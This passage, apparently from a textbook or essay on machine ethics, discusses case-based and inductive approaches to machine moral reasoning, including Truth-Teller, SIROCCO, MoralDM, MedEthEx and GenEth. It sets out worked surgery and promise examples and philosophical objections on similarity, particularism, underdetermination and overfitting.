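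Next, the program compares the strength of the matched reasons. One reason is stronger than another if more critical consequences depend on it, or if it rates higher on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle and lower on none. Victor's fairness reason is stronger because a client relies on her lawyer more than opposing players rely on a coach. The program then selects the points worth mentioning and turns them into prose. It produces one argument that Victor has the better grounds for honesty and another that Terry does.

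Truth-Teller's comparison depends on the cases it is given. When the second dilemma is about Josh, and a murderer has asked him for the next victim's address, the program reports that a life is at stake only in Josh's case and that the two cases are hard to compare.

Five ethicists graded 20 of these texts, on randomly chosen pairs of cases, as they would grade undergraduates' short answers. Out of 10, the program averaged 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context. Two texts by people, a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor, averaged 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8. Two of the program's texts scored higher than the weaker human one on every measure. However, the human texts covered different pairs of cases, and two texts are a small sample. Strong was also one of the graders. Several graders complained that the program's texts never considered what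 would follow if a fact were different, and they questioned some of the matches it made under broad headings. One objected to pairing professional status with financial gain merely because both are benefits.

McLaren's later program, SIROCCO, searches a whole collection of cases. *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) starts from the difficulty of applying abstract principles to concrete facts. For example, no definition of "public safety" is precise enough for a program to deduce what an engineer should do about a particular bridge. But when an ethics board explains a decision, it often ties a principle to specific facts, and many such explanations together define the principle by example.

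SIROCCO first retrieves stored cases that share many facts with the new one. It then checks a smaller group of these to see whether the facts are connected in the same way. It collects the principles and precedents that the board cited in the best matches and suggests them to the user. McLaren found that SIROCCO retrieved relevant material better than a version without the ties between principles and facts, and better than a program that searched the full text. Recording the order of events seems to have been less useful, since a test did not show that it improved retrieval.

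More recently, Rauch's *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* presents a method for turning published ethics opinions into structured cases that a program can search. Evaluators with engineering training found each of its five ways of presenting a case helpful. Like SIROCCO, the method leaves the decision to people, so a poor match wastes a reader's time but does not by itself harm anyone.

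MoralDM, a program from Kenneth Forbus's group at Northwestern University, chooses between options in a dilemma. The online notes *MoralDM* describe two mechanisms. One applies established ethical rules, including rules about protected values, things people refuse to trade away, such as human life. The other compares the new dilemma with similar ones that already have an answer. The developers checked the program's choices against those of participants in psychology experiments, so a good score meant that it chose as most participants had.

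The original program compared a new dilemma with every stored one, which would take too long with a large case base. In 2015, Joseph Blass and Forbus extended it with structure mapping, a method that matches the relations within two stories and gives less weight to their subject matter. For example, a stored case might describe a nurse who breaks a patient's confidence because his silence about an infection endangers the ward, while the new case describes an engineer whose client is hiding a cracked beam from his tenants. Structure mapping pairs the patient with the client and the ward with the tenants, because in each story one person's secret endangers others and telling would protect them. It scores how well the stories match and proposes adding to the new story whatever appears only in the stored one, including the verdict that telling is permissible.

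Matching relations is closer to how people draw analogies than counting shared features, but it can still give the wrong verdict. A dissident's secret endangers a dictatorship, and an informer could protect the regime by telling the police. The relations are the same as in the earlier case, but the verdict should not carry over, because the dictatorship has no claim to protection. The program can account for that only if someone has encoded who deserves protection.

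### A surgery, a stabbing and a refusal

In a smaller example, where every step can be checked, each case has four yes-or-no features: whether someone cuts a person, the person consents, the cutter is a doctor, and the cutting is for the person's benefit. The case base holds the first two rows of this table, and the machine has to judge the other two.

| Case | Cutting | Consent | Doctor | Benefit | Right verdict |
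|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surgery | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Permitted |
| Stabbing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Wrong |
| Surgery on a competent patient who refuses it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Wrong |
| Emergency surgery on an unconscious patient | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Permitted |

Operating on a patient who refuses differs from ordinary surgery only in consent, so the distance between the two cases is 1. It differs from the stabbing in two features, whether a doctor acts and whether the person benefits, so that distance is 2. The machine therefore copies the verdict on ordinary surgery and permits the operation. This verdict is badly wrong, even though both stored verdicts and the arithmetic are right.

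An obvious fix is to give consent more weight. If a difference in consent adds 3 to the distance and other differences still add 1, the refused operation is 3 from ordinary surgery and 2 from the stabbing, so the machine forbids it. This works whenever consent weighs more than the other two differing features combined, which here means any weight above 2.

This repair fails for the unconscious patient. She has not consented, a doctor is operating, and the operation is for her benefit, so her row is identical to that of the patient who refused. The distance between the two cases is 0 under any weighting, so the machine must give both the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them.

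Only a new feature can separate the emergency operation from the refused one. Suppose the designers add "refusal", which is 1 when the person objects and 0 otherwise. The stabbing victim and the competent patient both object. With the old weight of 3 for consent, the emergency operation is now at a distance of 3 from both ordinary surgery and the stabbing. Lowering consent to 1 and giving refusal a weight of 2 classifies both new cases correctly. The refused operation is then 3 from surgery and 2 from the stabbing, while the emergency operation is 1 from surgery and 4 from the stabbing.

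This would soon stop working. Another unconscious patient may carry a signed card refusing blood transfusions, and a different patient may have consented only because the surgeon lied about the risks. The designers could widen "refusal" to cover the card and narrow "consent" to exclude consent obtained by deception. But they would first have to judge that a signed card still binds and that a lie makes consent void, and they would then give the machine these judgements as ones and zeros.

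### Likeness in which respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972) that calling two things similar conveys almost nothing until somebody adds in what respect. His example was luggage at an airport, which has no single true grouping. A spectator may group the bags by shape and colour, while the pilot is interested in their weight and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going.

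Counting all the similarities between two things doesn't help, because there are infinitely many. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (Guarini, 2010) proves this by noting that any two people are alike in not being identical to one fish, in not being identical to two fish, and so on forever. A similar argument produces infinitely many differences. A comparison therefore has to be restricted to the relevant respects before it can begin.

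In the surgery example, the designers imposed that restriction when they chose the four columns. Nobody would object to leaving out the day of the week or the colour of the scalpel, so it is easy to overlook that choosing the columns was a moral decision. A hospital in a segregated city in 1950 might well have included a column for the patient's race. The weights are moral choices too. Setting consent at 3 treats a person's consent as more important than a doctor's skill and a medical benefit combined, an ethical claim that many people would accept.

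So comparing cases by similarity doesn't let the machine avoid moral judgement, because someone has to make many moral judgements to define similarity. Defenders of the method have replies, two of which have some merit.

The machine could work out the weights from the stored verdicts instead of having designers set them. If the refused operation is stored as "wrong", the machine can infer that consent outweighs doctor and benefit together. The moral judgement then comes from the verdicts, which are assumed to be right. But the machine is now inferring a general principle about what matters and how much, so the method has become a form of induction and depends on whether induction works.

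The other reply is that weights matter less as the case base grows. Four yes-or-no features allow only 16 combinations. Once each has a stored verdict, every new case matches an old one exactly, and no weighting is needed. This is true, and in a narrow domain it may be the best answer. But it works only if two cases with the same recorded features never deserve different verdicts, and that condition easily fails, as it did with the unconscious patient. Adding features to separate such cases would soon bring back the hospital's million combinations.

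### Features that change sides

Even the features on a complete list might not have fixed weights. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, holds a view called holism about reasons, on which a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. If I borrow a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it to you. But Dancy thinks that if I then learn you stole it from the library, I may have no reason at all to give it back to you.

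The surgery example can show what this does to a measure of distance. An untrained man offers to take out a willing friend's appendix, for the friend's benefit, though a hospital is nearby. His row is (1, 1, 0, 1), and presumably he should not do it. His case differs from ordinary surgery only in the feature "doctor" and from the stabbing in consent and benefit. To get the verdict right, the machine needs

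weight of doctor > weight of consent + weight of benefit.

Now a doctor cuts a prisoner who doesn't consent, in order to hurt him. The row is (1, 0, 1, 0). This case differs from ordinary surgery in consent and benefit, and from the stabbing only in "doctor". It is also wrong, so the machine needs

weight of consent + weight of benefit > weight of doctor.

No weights satisfy both conditions. Being a doctor helps to justify the cut in an operating theatre, but in the prison it makes the cut worse, if anything, because the doctor is betraying his profession. The distance measure counts his being a doctor as a similarity between the torture and surgery.

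Storing more cases solves this particular problem. If the amateur operation is stored with its verdict, the machine gets both cases right with equal weights. Holism is therefore less of a problem for a large case base than for any single set of weights. Its more serious consequence is that a close match doesn't guarantee the right verdict, because any small change could reverse a feature's role and the distances don't show which changes do.

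Dancy's critics reply that the feature was badly chosen. "Doctor" is a crude stand-in for features such as skill used to heal and the betrayal of a duty of care, and each of these may always count in the same direction. Guarini thinks that some of Dancy's own distinctions help this reply. Dancy separates features that count for or against an act from those that only strengthen another feature or allow it to count at all. For example, a victim's blamelessness may make killing worse, while killing itself always counts against an act. The critics may be right, but finding features that always count in the same direction takes a lot of moral analysis, and the designers would have to finish it before they could measure distances between cases.

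### The casuists' reply

People compare cases all the time without computing distances, and some do it well. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended casuistry, the practice of settling moral questions by comparing them with paradigm cases. It had been in disrepute since the seventeenth century, when Blaise Pascal mocked Jesuit casuists for excusing almost anything. Jonsen and Toulmin had both worked with a US commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s. Its members often agreed about particular experiments while disagreeing about the principles behind their answers.

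On this view, Goodman's problem is real, but people solve it every day. An experienced person picks out the similarity that matters in a case, much as an experienced doctor picks out the symptom that matters, without needing a list of weights. Beauchamp (2003), in *The Nature of Applied Ethics*, accepts that principles need supplementing with things such as paradigm cases, but asks exactly how cases do this.

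Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar offer part of an answer with a method they call moral consistency reasoning. A person notices that she has judged two apparently similar cases differently. She looks for relevant differences between them and tests each one she finds on another case. If none holds up, she gives up the verdict she is less sure of.

The two operations without consent show how this could work. A physician permits one and forbids the other, and a colleague asks her why. She suggests that one patient was unconscious. The colleague then describes a man who refused the operation while clear-headed and fainted an hour later. The physician thinks operating on him would still be wrong, so being unconscious can't be the difference. What matters is that he had refused. She found this feature, which the four columns lacked, by judging an invented case rather than a stored one. If every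 stored verdict is right, conflicting verdicts on similar cases always mean that the description has left something out.

This is a good account of how people improve a case base, but it doesn't show that a machine could do the same by comparing rows, because each step depended on the physician's judgement. The machine could usefully report the clash, but it couldn't propose the example of the man who fainted.

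If someone with trained judgement can always find some relevant difference between cases, old cases may not constrain her at all. Legal theorists have the same worry about precedent. In a thesis on the common law, Stevens (2016) rejects theories on which judges follow rules laid down in earlier cases and prefers theories based on analogy. She writes that the main difficulty for theories based on analogy is to show that precedents can stop judges from simply following their own values. Her solution treats the judge as someone assessing an argument made up of an analogy and a rule. Under that rule, the judge must follow the earlier decision if the cases are alike, but the judge still has to assess whether they are.

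Defenders of current AI could say that new programs have the trained judgement the old ones lacked. The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that earlier systems were nowhere near having the perception that even basic moral skill requires, and that capable language models appear to have it. A language model can read about the man who fainted and point out his refusal without anyone providing a column for it. But the model must still respond to some differences and ignore others, and its training has determined which. The post's main evidence is an invitation to try a good model, and a fluent answer to one case doesn't show whether the same model would notice the same difference in the next.

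### Can anyone say what makes two cases alike?

If a machine learns from training which cases are alike, its users will want to know what standards it applies. Guarini asks whether anybody can put such standards into words. He looks for ones that are "surveyable", meaning short and simple enough for a person to think about consciously. A principle that filled 1,000 volumes of an encyclopaedia would not qualify, though a computer might use it easily. He estimates that the more than 200 million lines of code in one version of the Debian operating system would fill about that many volumes.

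He defends modest standards about what a feature contributes, such as "killing a person counts against an act". Each standard describes one way cases can be alike, and other features may outweigh the one it describes. These standards are easy to survey, but removing the moral words from them is harder. For example, "promising to do something is a reason to do it" is too broad, because only some promises bind. A father may promise to take his daughter to a parade, but a stranger who makes her the same promise without asking her parents does something wrong. Stating in purely factual terms which promises bind would require describing a large part of family and professional life. "Consent" in the surgery example is hard to define factually for the same reason.

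A case can also receive a different verdict from the cases it most resembles. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of a woman who wakes up connected to a violinist who will die if she disconnects herself. Thomson compares this to a pregnancy that results from rape and argues that if the woman may disconnect herself, abortion is permissible in such a pregnancy. Some people who first judged the two cases differently have changed their minds after noticing the similarity. In a small neural network that Guarini trained on cases of killing and letting die, one case of this kind lay closer to the permitted cases than to the forbidden ones, yet the network classified it as forbidden.

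That result is not necessarily a mistake, since killing might outweigh everything the case shares with the permitted ones. Guarini asks anyone who admits two cases are alike but treats them differently to name a difference that justifies doing so. Two people can both meet this demand and still disagree, if one gives more weight to the similarities and the other to the differences.

The demand also applies only to a few cases at a time. With 100 cases, there are 100³, or a million, possible statements of the form "this case is more like that one than like the other", and nobody could check them all for consistency. A computer might check many of them, but Guarini doubts that being told only which verdict fits best overall would help anyone decide. If a physician asks the care robot why it copied one old case rather than another, it helps her little to hear that the distances were 2 and 3.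 It is more useful to hear that both patients had refused while able to understand the risks, because she can dispute that.

### The same situation, another person

The philosopher Robert Sparrow raises an objection that would still apply even if the likeness between cases could be measured perfectly. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) draws on Raimond Gaita's work to argue that an ethical dilemma belongs to a particular person in a way that a mathematical problem does not.

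Sparrow imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car crash. With great effort, the doctors could probably give his father another ten years of diminished life. If they stop, his father will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise, does what it suggests and sleeps soundly. Sparrow finds this shallow, and most readers probably will too. Nobody would call a man shallow for using an app to calculate his mortgage repayments. Adam's decision remains his own, and if he comes to regret it, he can't take comfort in having followed the best advice available.

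Sparrow adds that a person's character and life history can be part of the dilemma, so two people in outwardly identical circumstances may face different dilemmas. This seems to be a problem for any method that applies verdicts from old cases to new ones, because the app's stored cases would be other people's dilemmas.

The threat is smaller than it looks, because Sparrow explicitly denies that two people who face Adam's dilemma may decide differently and be "equally right". Peter Winch came closer to saying that in a 1965 essay on Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*, in which Captain Vere condemns to death a sailor he believes is innocent before God. Winch thought that he could not have done this himself, but that Vere had not acted wrongly. On Sparrow's view, by contrast, if the right decision differs between two sons, their dilemmas must differ too. For example, one son may have promised his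 father never to let him linger on machines. A promise can be a feature of a case like any other, so the problem is again that descriptions are incomplete. Some facts about a life may be too subtle for anyone to write down, which would limit the method but would not show that verdicts never carry over from one case to another.

The rest of Sparrow's argument concerns authority and responsibility. He holds that moral advice gets its weight from the life of the person who gives it, and that a machine has no such life and cannot feel remorse. Both claims could be true even if the app's advice were correct. He also denies that anyone can calculate how reliable a source of moral advice is. At least where the answer is clear, that is harder to accept alongside his view that moral questions have right and wrong answers. For example, a source that permitted surgery on competent patients who refuse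 it would be unreliable, whoever was asking.

The objection matters most where the right decision depends on who is making it, as it may for a son at a bedside. But whether a care robot tells the physician that a patient has refused her tablet should depend on the patient and the drug. Two patients alike in both respects have a claim to the same treatment, whichever nurse or machine is on duty. Sparrow himself accepts that machines will act in ethically charged situations and that their choices can be better or worse. In his view, the people who design and use the machines are responsible for those choices, and where the stakes are high enough, that may be a strong reason not to use the machine.

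## Learning a general principle from judged cases

The alternative to deciding a new case by its similarity to judged ones is induction, which means inferring a general principle from the judged cases. MedEthEx, the Andersons' program for cases where a patient refuses treatment, is a good example because it is small enough to check by hand. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) report that four judged cases were enough for the program to decide all 18 possible cases.

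### From a refusal to a row of numbers

MedEthEx is used only to decide whether a health worker should accept a competent adult patient's refusal of a treatment the worker recommended or try again to change the patient's mind. Treating the patient by force is not an option.

The team scores both options on three prima facie duties: to prevent harm, to improve the patient's life, and to respect the patient's autonomy. The duties come from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. The team left out the book's fourth principle, justice. Scores for harm and benefit run from −2 to 2. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting the patient's decision scores 2 if it is fully autonomous and 1 if it isn't. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands enough and no outside pressure, pain, medication or irrational fear has distorted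 it.

Accepting a refusal and trying again have opposite scores for harm and for benefit, so when accepting scores −2 for harm, trying again scores 2. A case can therefore have three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, for a total of 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. The program trained on four of them. Each row below gives harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Accept | Try again | Better option | Better minus worse |
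|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | (−2, −2, 2) | (2, 2, −1) | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
| A drug that would only ease some symptoms, because of a false rumour | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 1, −1) | Accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | (−1, −1, 1) | (1, 1, −1) | Try again | (2, 2, −2) |
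| Safe surgery on a disfiguring growth, because he is depressed | (0, −2, 1) | (0, 2, −1) | Try again | (0, 4, −2) |

The verdicts came from the team's own ethicist and from a book on medical decisions by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock.

### Searching for a rule

MedEthEx learns by inductive logic programming, a family of methods for inferring rules written in formal logic. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) describe the general set-up in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*. The program receives positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge. It searches for a rule that, together with the background knowledge, implies every positive example and none of the negative ones. Designers often narrow the search by restricting the form a rule may take.

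In MedEthEx, the positive examples are the four entries in the table's last column. The negative examples are the same comparisons with the options exchanged, which reverses every sign. (4, 4, −3) is a negative example because trying again is not better than accepting in the antibiotic case. A rule is a list of clauses, and each clause sets a minimum for some or all of the three differences. One option is better than another if the differences between them meet every minimum in at least one clause.

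The program builds a clause around a positive example and keeps the clause as loose as it can without admitting a negative one. For the chemotherapy case, (2, 2, −2), the clause has to exclude the negative example (4, 4, −3). That example is higher on harm and benefit, so only a minimum on autonomy can exclude it, and the program requires autonomy of at least −2. The clause also has to exclude the reversed rumour case, (0, 2, −2), which differs from the chemotherapy case only on harm, so the program requires harm of at least 1. These minimums also exclude the other two negative examples, so the clause needs no condition on benefit.

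The finished rule has four clauses:

- autonomy ≥ 3
- harm ≥ −1, benefit ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1
- harm ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −2
- benefit ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ −2

The health worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would allow some preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Otherwise the worker should accept the refusal. Anderson and Anderson say in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* that this principle gives the correct verdict in the other 14 cases. They believe that nobody had stated it before, although it was implicit in ethicists' judgements.

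The Andersons later used the principle in EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. In EthEl, notifying a supervisor replaces trying again. But notifying a supervisor takes the matter beyond the patient and the person asking her. The four training cases can't show whether the same rule should govern this and asking her again.

### What settled the other 14 cases

If the four verdicts were the only constraint, each of the other 14 cases could be labelled either way, which would give 2¹⁴ = 16,384 labellings equally consistent with the training cases. MedEthEx produced one of these labellings, so something besides the verdicts must have ruled out the other 16,383.

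The generalization from judged cases to new ones came mostly from an assumption that Anderson and colleagues call a commonsense inference. The assumption is that if an option is right in one case, it is also right in any other case where it compares at least as well with the alternative on every duty as it did in the first. The form of the rule guarantees this, because its clauses set only minimums.

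Accepting the refusal was right in the antibiotic case, even though that case combines the greatest harm with the greatest loss of benefit. By the commonsense inference, accepting is also right in the other eight cases where the decision is fully autonomous. The rumour case settles one more, in which the decision is not fully autonomous but nothing is at stake, and the chemotherapy and surgery cases settle another three. Together, these four cases settle 12 of the other 14.

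In the remaining two cases, the decision is not fully autonomous, no benefit is at stake, and the treatment would prevent some harm in one case and severe harm in the other. The commonsense inference rules out trying again only for the lesser harm, so the worker could accept both refusals, try again in both cases, or try again only where the harm is severe. The inference has reduced 16,384 labellings to these three.

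The program makes the final choice by favouring loose clauses. The chemotherapy clause places no condition on benefit, so it covers both remaining cases, and the verdict in each is to try again. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of dividing up the cases would fit and that their program is biased towards constraining as few duties as possible.

This bias affects the most interesting claim made for the principle. Anderson and colleagues think it supports Ross's view that violating the duty not to harm is worse than failing to do good. But a rule that treats harm and benefit alike also fits all four training verdicts. Under this rule, a small amount of either scores one point and a large amount scores two, and the worker should try again if the decision is not fully autonomous and the total is at least two. The totals for the rumour, chemotherapy and surgery cases are one,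 two and two. The rule differs from MedEthEx's principle in only one of the 18 cases, where some harm and no benefit is at stake. Any support for Ross therefore has to come from ethicists' judgement of that case, which was not among the four used for training.

Whether adding up weighted duties can capture the ethicists' judgements also depends on the scoring scale that the team chose. Anderson and colleagues used logical clauses partly because fixed weights could not express how the duties relate. (Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx as adding up weighted duties, which appears to be a mistake.) If h, b and a are the weights of harm, benefit and autonomy, the chemotherapy verdict requires 2h + 2b > 2a, and the antibiotic verdict requires 4h + 4b < 3a. No positive weights satisfy both, so the team is right about its own scales. But if accepting a fully autonomous decision scored 6 instead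 of 2, the weights h = 1.1, b = 0.6 and a = 1 would reproduce MedEthEx's principle in all 18 cases.

### GenEth

The Andersons accept that MedEthEx assumed a particular set of duties and a narrow range of scores. Their later program, *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), starts without either. An ethicist enters a dilemma with two options, says which is better, and specifies which features matter and how strongly each is present. GenEth then infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature. The Andersons have used it in four domains: reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving.

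The driving cases show how GenEth revises a rule. In the first, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object ahead, so the car should leave her in control. The two options differ only in respect for the driver's autonomy, and GenEth's first rule has a single condition, a minimum on autonomy. In the second, a driver keeps wandering out of his lane. The car should take control even though this respects his autonomy less, so the first rule gives the wrong answer. GenEth tightens the existing clause and adds another that favors an option if it does more to keep the car in its lane. The revised rule already covers the third case, in which a driver is speeding to a hospital.

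In the fourth case, a bale of hay lies in the road and another vehicle is following too closely for the driver to brake suddenly. The ethicist needs stronger scores than the scale allows, so GenEth widens the scale, tightens a clause again and adds one about preventing collisions. After six cases, the rule has five clauses.

GenEth can also detect that a description is missing something. If two cases have identical rows but opposite verdicts, it looks for a new feature or a finer scale to tell them apart. This would expose the problem with the two operations without consent, where one patient had refused and the other was unconscious, but only after an ethicist had judged both. If she had judged only one, GenEth would apply that verdict to the other without detecting the problem.

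GenEth has fewer built-in assumptions than MedEthEx, but the ethicist has to supply the features and scores as she goes. As in MedEthEx, clauses set only minimums, so GenEth cannot learn from any number of cases that satisfying a duty more fully sometimes makes an option worse. If holism about reasons is right, the ethicist may have to redescribe the features whenever that happens.

The rule learned also depends on the learning program. The Andersons compared GenEth's rule for driving with one from a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions. The decision tree learned from the same cases, but its rule covered fewer untested ones. The Andersons count this in GenEth's favour, perhaps rightly, but two reasonable methods still drew different rules from the same verdicts.

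### The argument from underdetermination

Evidence underdetermines a theory when it fits rival theories equally well. Applied to moral cases, the argument is:

1. A finite set of verdicts that leaves some cases unjudged fits many rules.
2. Some of these rules disagree about the unjudged cases.
3. The verdicts cannot favour any of these rules, because they fit them all.
4. So a machine that settles on one rule relies on assumptions that it did not learn from those verdicts.

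Simple counting establishes the first two premises for MedEthEx. Someone might object to the third because a simple rule may deserve more trust than a complicated one that fits the cases equally well, but the preference for simplicity would then be one of the assumptions that the conclusion describes.

The conclusion is less damaging than it sounds, because an assumption that did not come from the cases can still be a good one. Few people would dispute the commonsense inference in cases of refused treatment. Supporters of inductive logic programming accept the conclusion too. Dyoub and colleagues explain that these programs can learn from a few examples because their background knowledge steers them towards certain rules, and they list this as an advantage.

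Scientists face the same problem and still make successful predictions. However, a physicist who extends the wrong rule may get a measurement that contradicts it, whatever her colleagues believe. When a moral rule fails on a new case, usually the only sign is that people judge its answer wrong, and they may share the assumption that caused the failure. A bad assumption could therefore last much longer in ethics than in physics.

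### Goodman's riddle

Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that which rule counts as simplest depends on the words used to state it. His example was an invented word, "grue". With 2030 as the cut-off date, an object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does.

Call an object "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue, so the same observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But an emerald first dug up in 2031 would be green under the first rule and blue under the second.

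Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed as contrived just because its definition mentions a date. He invented a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise", so for them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a date. A word is therefore simple only relative to the vocabulary a speaker starts with. Goodman's solution was that people should project the words they have projected successfully in the past. Many philosophers think this is a fair description of what people do but a poor explanation of why it works.

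A similar problem arises in MedEthEx's training cases without any contrived words. Only one of the four patients makes a fully autonomous decision, and he is also the only one who refuses on religious grounds. A rule of respecting religious refusals and weighing all others would therefore fit the four verdicts as well as a rule based on autonomy. But suppose an atheist who fully understands her cancer refuses chemotherapy because she would rather spend her last months at home. Under the autonomy rule the health worker should accept her decision, while under the religious rule the health worker should try again to change her mind.

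MedEthEx cannot learn the religious rule because its rows have a number for autonomy and none for religion. The team chose autonomy before training began, using a modern theory of medical ethics. Nearly everyone would agree that autonomy is the better choice, but Anderson and colleagues say that the theory's respect for autonomy reflects a recent shift away from paternalism.

### Whether morality has a pattern

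The argument so far assumes that a right rule exists, even if the cases don't identify it. Some particularists doubt this. They hold that morality is shapeless, meaning that right acts have nothing in common that anyone could state in purely descriptive terms, such as who did what to whom and with what result. If that is true, every descriptive rule a program learns will eventually fail.

*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) argues against this view, starting from the role that descriptive information plays in moral judgement. Suppose we hear that someone broke a promise and judge that he acted wrongly. Then we learn that he had to break it to save a life, and we change our minds. If we later learn that many more people died because he broke it, we return to our first verdict. Both times, we change our verdict after learning only new descriptive information.

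Jackson, Pettit and Smith then ask how people learn to use a word like "right". People see a limited number of examples, then apply the word to new acts, and they often agree with one another. If right acts had no descriptive pattern in common, people could learn nothing from the examples, and their agreement would be hard to explain. So they conclude that there must be a pattern, however complicated. Their argument is compatible with holism, because a pattern can include a feature that counts for an act in one combination and against it in another. Saving a life, for example, can count for an act, but against it when many others die as a result.

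Cautious particularists can grant much of the argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains, they allow that there may be some moral principles and deny only that good moral thinking depends on having them. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, offers a limited defence of the bolder view that morality is shapeless. He responds to the charge that this view violates the platitude that words apply to things because of how those things are.

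In 1981, John McDowell gave the reply most relevant to machines, arguing that people may be able to extend a moral word to new cases only because they share certain concerns. An outsider without those concerns could study every past use of "cruel" and still be unable to predict the next one. On this view, examples teach only people who already share those concerns.

McDowell's reply points to a difference between human and machine learning. A child who learns what "cruel" means has been hurt, has wanted things and has seen other people cry, whereas MedEthEx has only four rows of numbers to learn from. Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that a pattern exists and that people can learn it from finitely many examples, a program with less to go on might learn a different one. A machine that predicted people's verdicts on new kinds of case from descriptions alone would be good evidence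 for their view. MedEthEx can't provide that evidence, because its cases come already scored for harm, benefit and autonomy, and deciding whether a refusal is fully autonomous takes moral judgement.

### How far the Andersons' reply succeeds

In *Machine Ethics*, their 2007 summary of the work, the Andersons say that a machine can infer a principle from correct judgements "at least in a limited domain". They don't claim that their method has learned ethics in general. They would confine machines to areas where ethicists agree, and they want the rules in a form that people can read and trace back to cases, which would let anyone inspect the assumptions the method depends on.

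MedEthEx covers a domain so narrow that an ethicist could judge all 18 cases in an afternoon, so the rule would not have to extend to any unjudged cases. Learning would then do little more than condense her verdicts into a sentence, though that would still help someone understand or criticise them. Judging every case soon becomes impractical in slightly larger domains. After six driving cases, GenEth's scales for its five duties allowed 9 × 5 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 18,225 rows of differences. Each dilemma accounts for a row and its reverse, so there are roughly 9,100 possible dilemmas, even if many of them could never occur on a road.

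Expert consensus provides weaker support. The Andersons began with medicine partly because they thought biomedical ethicists agreed more than other ethicists. But when they later asked five ethicists to judge dilemmas from GenEth's four domains, the five disagreed most about refused treatment. Agreement about verdicts also doesn't extend to the scales or the form of the rule, and these settled most of MedEthEx's cases.

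The strongest part of the reply is that people can read the learned rule, as GenEth's driving rule shows. One of its clauses makes an option better whenever it does more to keep the car in its lane, with no further conditions. A driver might swerve out of her lane to miss a child, in a car whose automatic control would steer straight back. That clause makes taking control better than leaving her alone, but another clause, about preventing harm to people, makes leaving her alone better, so the rule ranks each option above the other. Anderson and Anderson say that a rule from so few cases is incomplete and that more cases would refine it, and adding this one would force a repair. A careful reader can find the flaw in a few minutes, but nobody could find it by reading the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

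A readable rule is less useful for finding what its designers left out. A reviewer could not learn from MedEthEx's four clauses that the team set justice aside, or that the only patient whose decision counted as fully autonomous was also the only one with a religious objection. She would have to go back to the original cases and check what else the four patients had in common.

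## Under-learning and over-learning

If MedEthEx had built its rule around religion, it would have treated an accidental feature of its training cases as if it mattered. This error is over-learning, which engineers call overfitting. The opposite error is under-learning, or underfitting, in which a program learns a rule too crude to capture a distinction that matters.

### Ten promises

Suppose a designer trains a program on ten judged promises. Nine are ordinary ones, such as a promise to return a book, and the verdict on each is that the person should keep it. In the tenth, a woman on her way to meet a friend for lunch comes across a car crash, and the driver will die unless she stops to help. The verdict is that she should break her promise. All ten verdicts are right, and the program might learn any of three rules from them:

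- the strict rule: keep every promise
- the crash rule: break a promise only for a car crash on the way to lunch
- the life rule: break a promise when keeping it would cost a life

The strict rule scores nine out of ten and fails in every emergency. The crash rule scores ten out of ten but, like the strict rule, fails in the next emergency, when a man on his way to return a book sees a child drowning. The life rule also scores ten. It doesn't cover everything that matters about promises, but we will assume for now that it always gives the right verdict.

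If the designer compares only the strict rule and the crash rule, she will find that the crash rule gets one more case right. She would be correct to rank it higher, since it will do better if somebody else comes across a crash before lunch. But she cannot tell from the scores that both rules are wrong. The crash rule scores ten out of ten, so she has no errors to explain, and she could easily attribute the strict rule's one error to a mistake in the record.

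To tell under-learning from over-learning, she needs two measurements. Training error is the share of training cases on which a rule gives the wrong verdict. Error on new cases is the probability that it gives the wrong verdict on a case drawn at random from those the machine will meet. The gap is the error on new cases minus the training error.

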